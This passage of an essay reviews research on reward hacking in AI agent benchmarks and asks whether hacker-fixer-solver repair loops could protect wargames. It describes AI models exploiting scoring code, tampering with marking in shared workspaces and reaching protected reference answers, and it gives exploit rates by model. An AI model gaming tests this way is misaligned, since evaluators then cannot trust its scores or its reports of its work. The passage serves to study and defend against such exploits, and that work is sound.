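A month later, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested a repair method against models stronger than the one that made the repairs. First, three leading models attacked 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks without seeing the scoring code, and found exploits in 323 of them (16 per cent). An AI judge decided whether each high score came from an exploit or a genuine solution. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and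 found no false alarms.

Their repair method gives three roles to AI agents:

- The hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task.
- The fixer studies a successful exploit and changes the scoring so that it no longer works.
- The solver attempts the task honestly under the new scoring. If the solver fails, the loop discards the repair and the fixer tries again.

The hacker then attacks the repaired version. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row, or after ten rounds.

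The loop includes a solver because a scoring program could block every exploit by rejecting everything. Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this by accident on KernelBench, which asks for faster programs for graphics chips. To save time, they replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution. The attackers' success rate fell to zero, but the final scoring program also rejected every honest solution from two strong models, because the fixer had blocked a standard technique that the reference solution did not use. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asked it to relax the scoring. The two models' honest success rates rose to 98 and 92 per cent, and the attacks still failed.

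The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. After the repairs, the attack success rate on KernelBench fell from 76 per cent to zero for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 61 per cent to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers collected the attackers' submissions once and re-marked them under each version of the scoring. This method is fair if an attacker never learns whether its exploit worked, but an AI that could adjust after a failure might have done better.

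The 77 tasks taken from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of varied command-line work, were harder to protect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at exploiting them fell from 39 to 17 per cent, but the honest success rate also fell, from 76 to 65 per cent, partly because some repairs allowed only one way of doing the task.

### Luna against Opus

In October, an overlapping group improved the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They used GPT-5.6 Luna to repair Terminal Bench and SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra to repair KernelBench. The attackers were the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

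Before the loop starts, the new method moves the scoring program into a separate workspace and copies over only the files needed for scoring. During the loop, which runs for up to 15 rounds, repairs must pass three checks. A reviewer must confirm that the task still means the same thing, a stored set of honest solutions must pass, and a solver with no hints must complete the task from scratch.

The attackers worked under three conditions: with no help, with a list of known exploits, or with the scoring code in front of them. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, before and after the repairs:

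| Attacker | Honest attempts | Attacks, no help | Attacks, known exploits | Attacks, scoring code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 → 92.5 | 43.5 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 91.2 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7 → 79.1 | 23.2 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 40.2 |

This is the best evidence so far that a weaker model can protect a test against a stronger one. The repairs lowered scores for honest work by at most about two percentage points, and unaided attacks became much rarer. Known exploits became the least useful kind of attack, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the advice going out of date as the tests changed.

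The results in the last column are much less encouraging. When Claude Opus 5 could read the scoring code, it still succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts and beat 73 of the 102 tasks at least once in three attempts.

SETA was harder to repair than Terminal Bench. The repairs reduced Opus 5's attack success rate without help from 90 to 35 per cent, but it still succeeded 74 per cent of the time when it could see the code. They also did more damage than on Terminal Bench, cutting Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate from 92.5 to 84.5 per cent. On KernelBench, successful attacks without help almost disappeared, but attackers who read the code succeeded in 44 to 81 per cent of attempts.

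Across the three benchmarks, Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks without help. After the repairs, 201 of these withstood three attempts and 94 did not. Withstanding three attempts is weak evidence that any single task is secure, since an attacker that succeeds 63 per cent of the time would fail three times in a row about once in 20. The average recorded cost of repairing a task ranged from $1.45 on Terminal Bench to $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some of the judging and reviewing.

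### Making up for a weaker auditor

The case for using a weaker auditor rests on four advantages. It can read the scoring code, search for longer, share repairs between tasks, and remove whole classes of flaw at once. Zeng and colleagues tested several of these by leaving them out. The figures are again percentages of successful attempts by Claude Opus 5 on Terminal Bench:

| Version of the method | Honest attempts | No help | Known exploits | Code visible |
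|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| Hacker cannot read the scoring code | 93.8 | 25.8 | 15.7 | 91.2 |
| Up to 15 attacks collected first, then one repair | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| Scoring stays in the shared workspace | 91.2 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| No checks on the repairs | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

Auditors do better when they can read the scoring code. When they couldn't, Opus 5's unaided success after the repairs was twice as high. Zhong and colleagues had seen the same benefit on one KernelBench task, where hackers who read the code twice found an exploit that 49 attempts without it had missed. But access to the code gives auditors an advantage over attackers only if the attackers don't have it too. When both sides had it, the attacker succeeded 63 per cent of the time (top row).

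Longer search has diminishing returns, at least against an attacker without help. Opus 5's success rate fell from 30 per cent before the first round to 18 per cent after two rounds and 13 per cent after five, then by only one more point over the next ten. The repairs were still helping at the end against an attacker with the code, whose success rate fell from 73 to 63 per cent over those ten rounds.

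The order of the search also seems to matter. A loop that attacked again after each repair did better than collecting the attacks first and repairing once, although both versions allowed up to 45 attack attempts. The comparison slightly favors the loop, which cost about six times as much to run.

Pooled repairs work when tasks share their scoring code. All the KernelBench tasks that Zhong and colleagues used share a basic scoring program, and every repair in the final version for one task came from fixers working on 13 others. When fixers didn't pool repairs and the hacker couldn't read the code, 52 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks based on published exploits still worked. Pooling alone cut this to 6 per cent, code access alone to 2 per cent, and both together to zero. So pooling added little once the hacker could read the code. It also spread mistakes. One fixer corrected a shared repair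 that was blocking honest solutions, but the next exchange of repairs brought the fault back.

Removing a whole class of flaw is perhaps the soundest of the four advantages, because the auditor does not have to think of each exploit. For example, moving the scoring to a separate workspace stops an AI from tampering with it by any method. When Zeng and colleagues left this step out, known exploits worked in 82 per cent of attempts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar benefit from tighter limits on what agents could reach, which cut the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent and hardly changed the rate of honest success.

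Even so, with separation alone, Opus 5 succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts when it could read the code. It could no longer tamper with the marking, so it exploited gaps in the marking's checks instead.

Auditors can also mistake the repair of one flaw for the removal of its whole class. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the AI could reach the reference answer. A repair closed the route that an AI had used, and the recorded exploit no longer worked when replayed. However, a readable copy of protected material remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. Luo and colleagues therefore insist on testing a repair with fresh attempts as well as the old exploit. After they removed the copy, no further attempt reached the material, but they claim this only for the models and the number of attempts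 they used.

### Evidence that weaker audits miss things

These advantages matter because stronger models can find exploits that weaker ones miss. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared two models on 49 tasks that involve repairing real software. He counted a task as exploitable if a model's repair passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference repair when he ran both. Claude Sonnet 4 exploited 11 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same instructions, exploited 28 or 29 in each of three runs. An audit by the older model would have missed at least 17 tasks that the newer one could exploit.

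Some of those differences in behaviour may be harmless. If only the inputs mentioned in the task description count, the rates fall to 8 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 22 per cent for Sonnet 5.5, about the same ratio as before. Sonnet 4 had no repair loop and no extra attempts, so the experiment measures the gap without any attempt to compensate for it.

Zhong and colleagues accept that their loop can remove only the exploits its hacker finds. They argue that this matters less if the auditor and the AI under test belong to the same generation, because similar models will probably find similar exploits. Rajan's repeated runs only partly support this. The three runs of Sonnet 5.5 exploited 35 different tasks in total, and a single run exploited about four-fifths of these.

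Size also matters for much smaller auditors. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares auditing models with between 5 and 85 million parameters. The smallest were poor at telling exploits from honest answers. A 25-million-parameter model could catch answers that gained marks by being long, but catching manipulated software tests required 50 million parameters. Models larger than that did little better.

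Models also discover new exploits in ordinary use. Luo and colleagues looked for deliberate exploits in passing attempts on five benchmarks. On 49 software tasks that both models had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 used exploits on 24 per cent and the later Claude Fable 5 on 73 per cent. Fable 5 exploited all but one of the tasks that Opus 4.7 had exploited, plus 25 others. The rate was lower for later models, at 11 per cent for Fable 5.1 and zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on slightly different sets of tasks. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better behaviour, because the test set-ups also differed in whether models could reach the answers. A low rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that the flaws have gone.

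Professional repair can also leave exploits in a benchmark. Engineers spent 404 hours on a new version of SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits in 23, using only one attempt with access to the tests and one without. Some newer benchmarks were much harder to exploit. The same kind of attack worked on 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal Bench 4.1, and a more persistent AI red team failed to exploit any of the 61 scientific tasks it finished.

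The longest contest between attack and repair is in the board game Go. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced opponents trained only to beat such programs. These opponents played Go poorly but won by exploiting a weakness that apparently nobody had used before.

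In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness with nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had already met. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender, beat it in 81 per cent of games, though it did worse when KataGo had more time to search. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, and people find them easy to defend against.

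The comparison with benchmarks is imperfect. The rules of Go were sound, and Tseng and colleagues were repairing a neural network by giving it examples, which it learned to handle without learning the general idea. A fixer that edits written rules can state the general idea directly. For example, the designer of the blockade game defeats every form of scattering at once by letting each warship challenge four convoys. The Go result is therefore more worrying for a wargame in which an AI plays Red or acts as the referee than for a wargame's written rules.

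### Whether the method works on wargames

Suppose a tester runs the loop on the original blockade game. The hacker finds the scattering plan, and the fixer lets each warship challenge four convoys a week. The solver sends three escorted convoys, which still win 41 per cent of games, so the loop accepts the repair. The loop would do the same if boarding a freighter really did occupy a warship for a week, and it would then have removed Blue's best plan.

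Nobody can tell whether scattering is an exploit. Exploits are easier to identify on a benchmark, where the software is still broken or the answer was copied, but even there they can be misjudged. When Rajan showed his attacker none of the reference repair, 31 per cent of its supposed exploits turned out to be the correct repair. He could discover this because he had the reference. A wargame has no reference, and the two sides at Millennium Challenge never agreed whether Red's attack exploited a flaw in the game or was a valid finding.

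The solver has the same difficulty. It prevents repairs from making honest attempts fail, as the bottom row of the table of variants shows. Without any checks on the repairs, attacks succeeded less often than under the complete method, but 20 per cent of honest attempts that should have passed no longer did. Comparing only attack success rates would have favoured the version without checks.

In a wargame, a solver can confirm that a familiar plan still does as well as it did before the repair, but it cannot show that the repair has left intact a good plan nobody has thought of. The check therefore favours conventional plans. If the organisers of *Trillion Credit Squadron* had used this check, their honest solutions would have been fleets of about 20 big ships, and a rule banning small ships would have passed.

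The tester's advantage from reading the code also largely disappears. A player needs to know the rules of a rigid wargame, so an AI adviser is more like the attackers who could see the scoring code than those who could not. A simulation can hide its rules in software, but an adviser trained on thousands of plays may have worked them out. The tester could keep some advantage by changing a few values just before the test, such as the number of convoys one warship can challenge, and telling the adviser only what a commander would know.

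A benchmark can also still be useful with a few exploits left in it. After the repairs, Opus 5 without help could still exploit 18 of the 102 Terminal Bench tasks in three attempts, which would raise its score by at most 18 points. A test of strategic advice may use a single game, so one exploit could decide the whole result. If a repaired wargame were as secure as a typical repaired Terminal Bench task, Opus 5 would have about a 72 per cent chance of breaking it within three attempts after reading the rules. Nobody knows whether wargames are easier or harder to break than those tasks.

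A tester also can't rely on the adviser to show restraint. Developers can train a model not to copy a benchmark's answers, but scattering freighters is legal in the game, so even a model that avoids cheating might do it.

Other parts of the method carry over better. Changing one rule can open a new loophole in a wargame, just as it can in a scoring program, and the 1982 *Trillion Credit Squadron* rules did so. It therefore makes sense to search again after every repair. Pooling repairs could help an organisation that builds many scenarios on the same simulation. A computer can also replay a rigid game often enough for many rounds of search and repair.

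### Games with an AI referee

Two experiments with written marking criteria come closer to a refereed game, because an AI judge decides whether an answer is good. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a poor answer that met every criterion, a judge confirmed that it was poor, and another agent revised the criteria to catch it. The better of two answers was identified 77 per cent of the time with the revised criteria, compared with 70 per cent with criteria that a model had written in one go. The researchers could measure this because they already knew which answer in each pair was better, but testers don't know this about plans in a crisis.

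Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *ImpossibleRubrics* that the number of exploits depends heavily on who is checking. They used questions that demanded a firm conclusion from evidence that could not support one. For each question, they wrote a certificate listing what an honest answer had to acknowledge and could not claim. An AI wrote marking criteria without seeing the certificate, and an attacker tried to score well under them. The criteria counted as exploited if the attacker scored at least as well as an honest answer while violating the certificate.

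The researchers then kept 45 sets of criteria, the attackers' answers and the scores the same, and changed only the set-up of the AI that compared the answers with the certificates. The exploited share was 33, 76 or 67 per cent, depending on the set-up. The judgement varied this much even though the AI had a written certificate to follow, so an AI that has to decide for itself whether a wargame strategy is realistic may do worse.

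Certificates could still partly substitute for ground truth. Before an audit of the blockade game, a naval officer who had not seen the rules could list things that no plan should depend on, such as a ship being in two places in the same week or a warship ignoring a freighter beside it. If a winning plan depended on something on the list, the loop would treat it as an exploit. People would judge any other surprising plans.

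The officer should also list some plans that ought to have a reasonable chance of working, such as chartering neutral ships, in case the game undervalues them. Qin and colleagues learned to guard against one-sided certificates after an early version penalised people for overstating in one direction but not the other. Both lists would be limited by the officer's knowledge.

### Flaws the method could still catch

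The loop works best on flaws that someone can recognise without knowing how a real crisis would end:

| Flaw | How the loop could recognise it | How it could check the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The software departs from the written rules | Compare the result with the rulebook | Replay legal moves whose results the rulebook settles |
| A player sees or changes something off limits | Compare the player's access with a list of what each side may know and alter | Play ordinary games and confirm that they still run |
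| The game allows something physically impossible | Check ships, fuel and travel times for consistency | Replay ordinary movements |
| An AI playing Red has a blind spot | Try the winning plan against several different opponents | Attack the retrained Red with newly trained opponents |
| A referee rewards persuasive wording | Submit the same move in plain and persuasive words | Confirm that changes of substance still affect the ruling |
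| One plan beats everything | Play it against many opponents and plans | Ask an expert, because the plan may be good strategy |

The trick of resending freighters in the same week Red turned them back belongs in the top row if the rulebook forbids it. If the rulebook allows it, a list of travel times might still show the ships could not have made the journey. The original scattering plan belongs in the bottom row.

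The loop would not detect that the blockade game leaves out shipowners, because their absence gives a hacker no exploit to find. For the same reason, it would not detect a wrong figure that helps every plan equally.

Rajan also used a technique that may suit wargames better than a direct attack. He took correct answers to 40 scientific tasks, spoiled them in known ways, and ran them through the scoring programs. Five programs accepted clearly wrong answers, and his attacks had found none of those five faults. A wargame tester could damage a plan in a way that should make it worse, then check whether the score falls. In the original blockade game, Blue can scatter its freighters, give up all three escorts, and still win every time. From that result, the tester would know which rule to ask the naval officer about, even if no one had suspected it.
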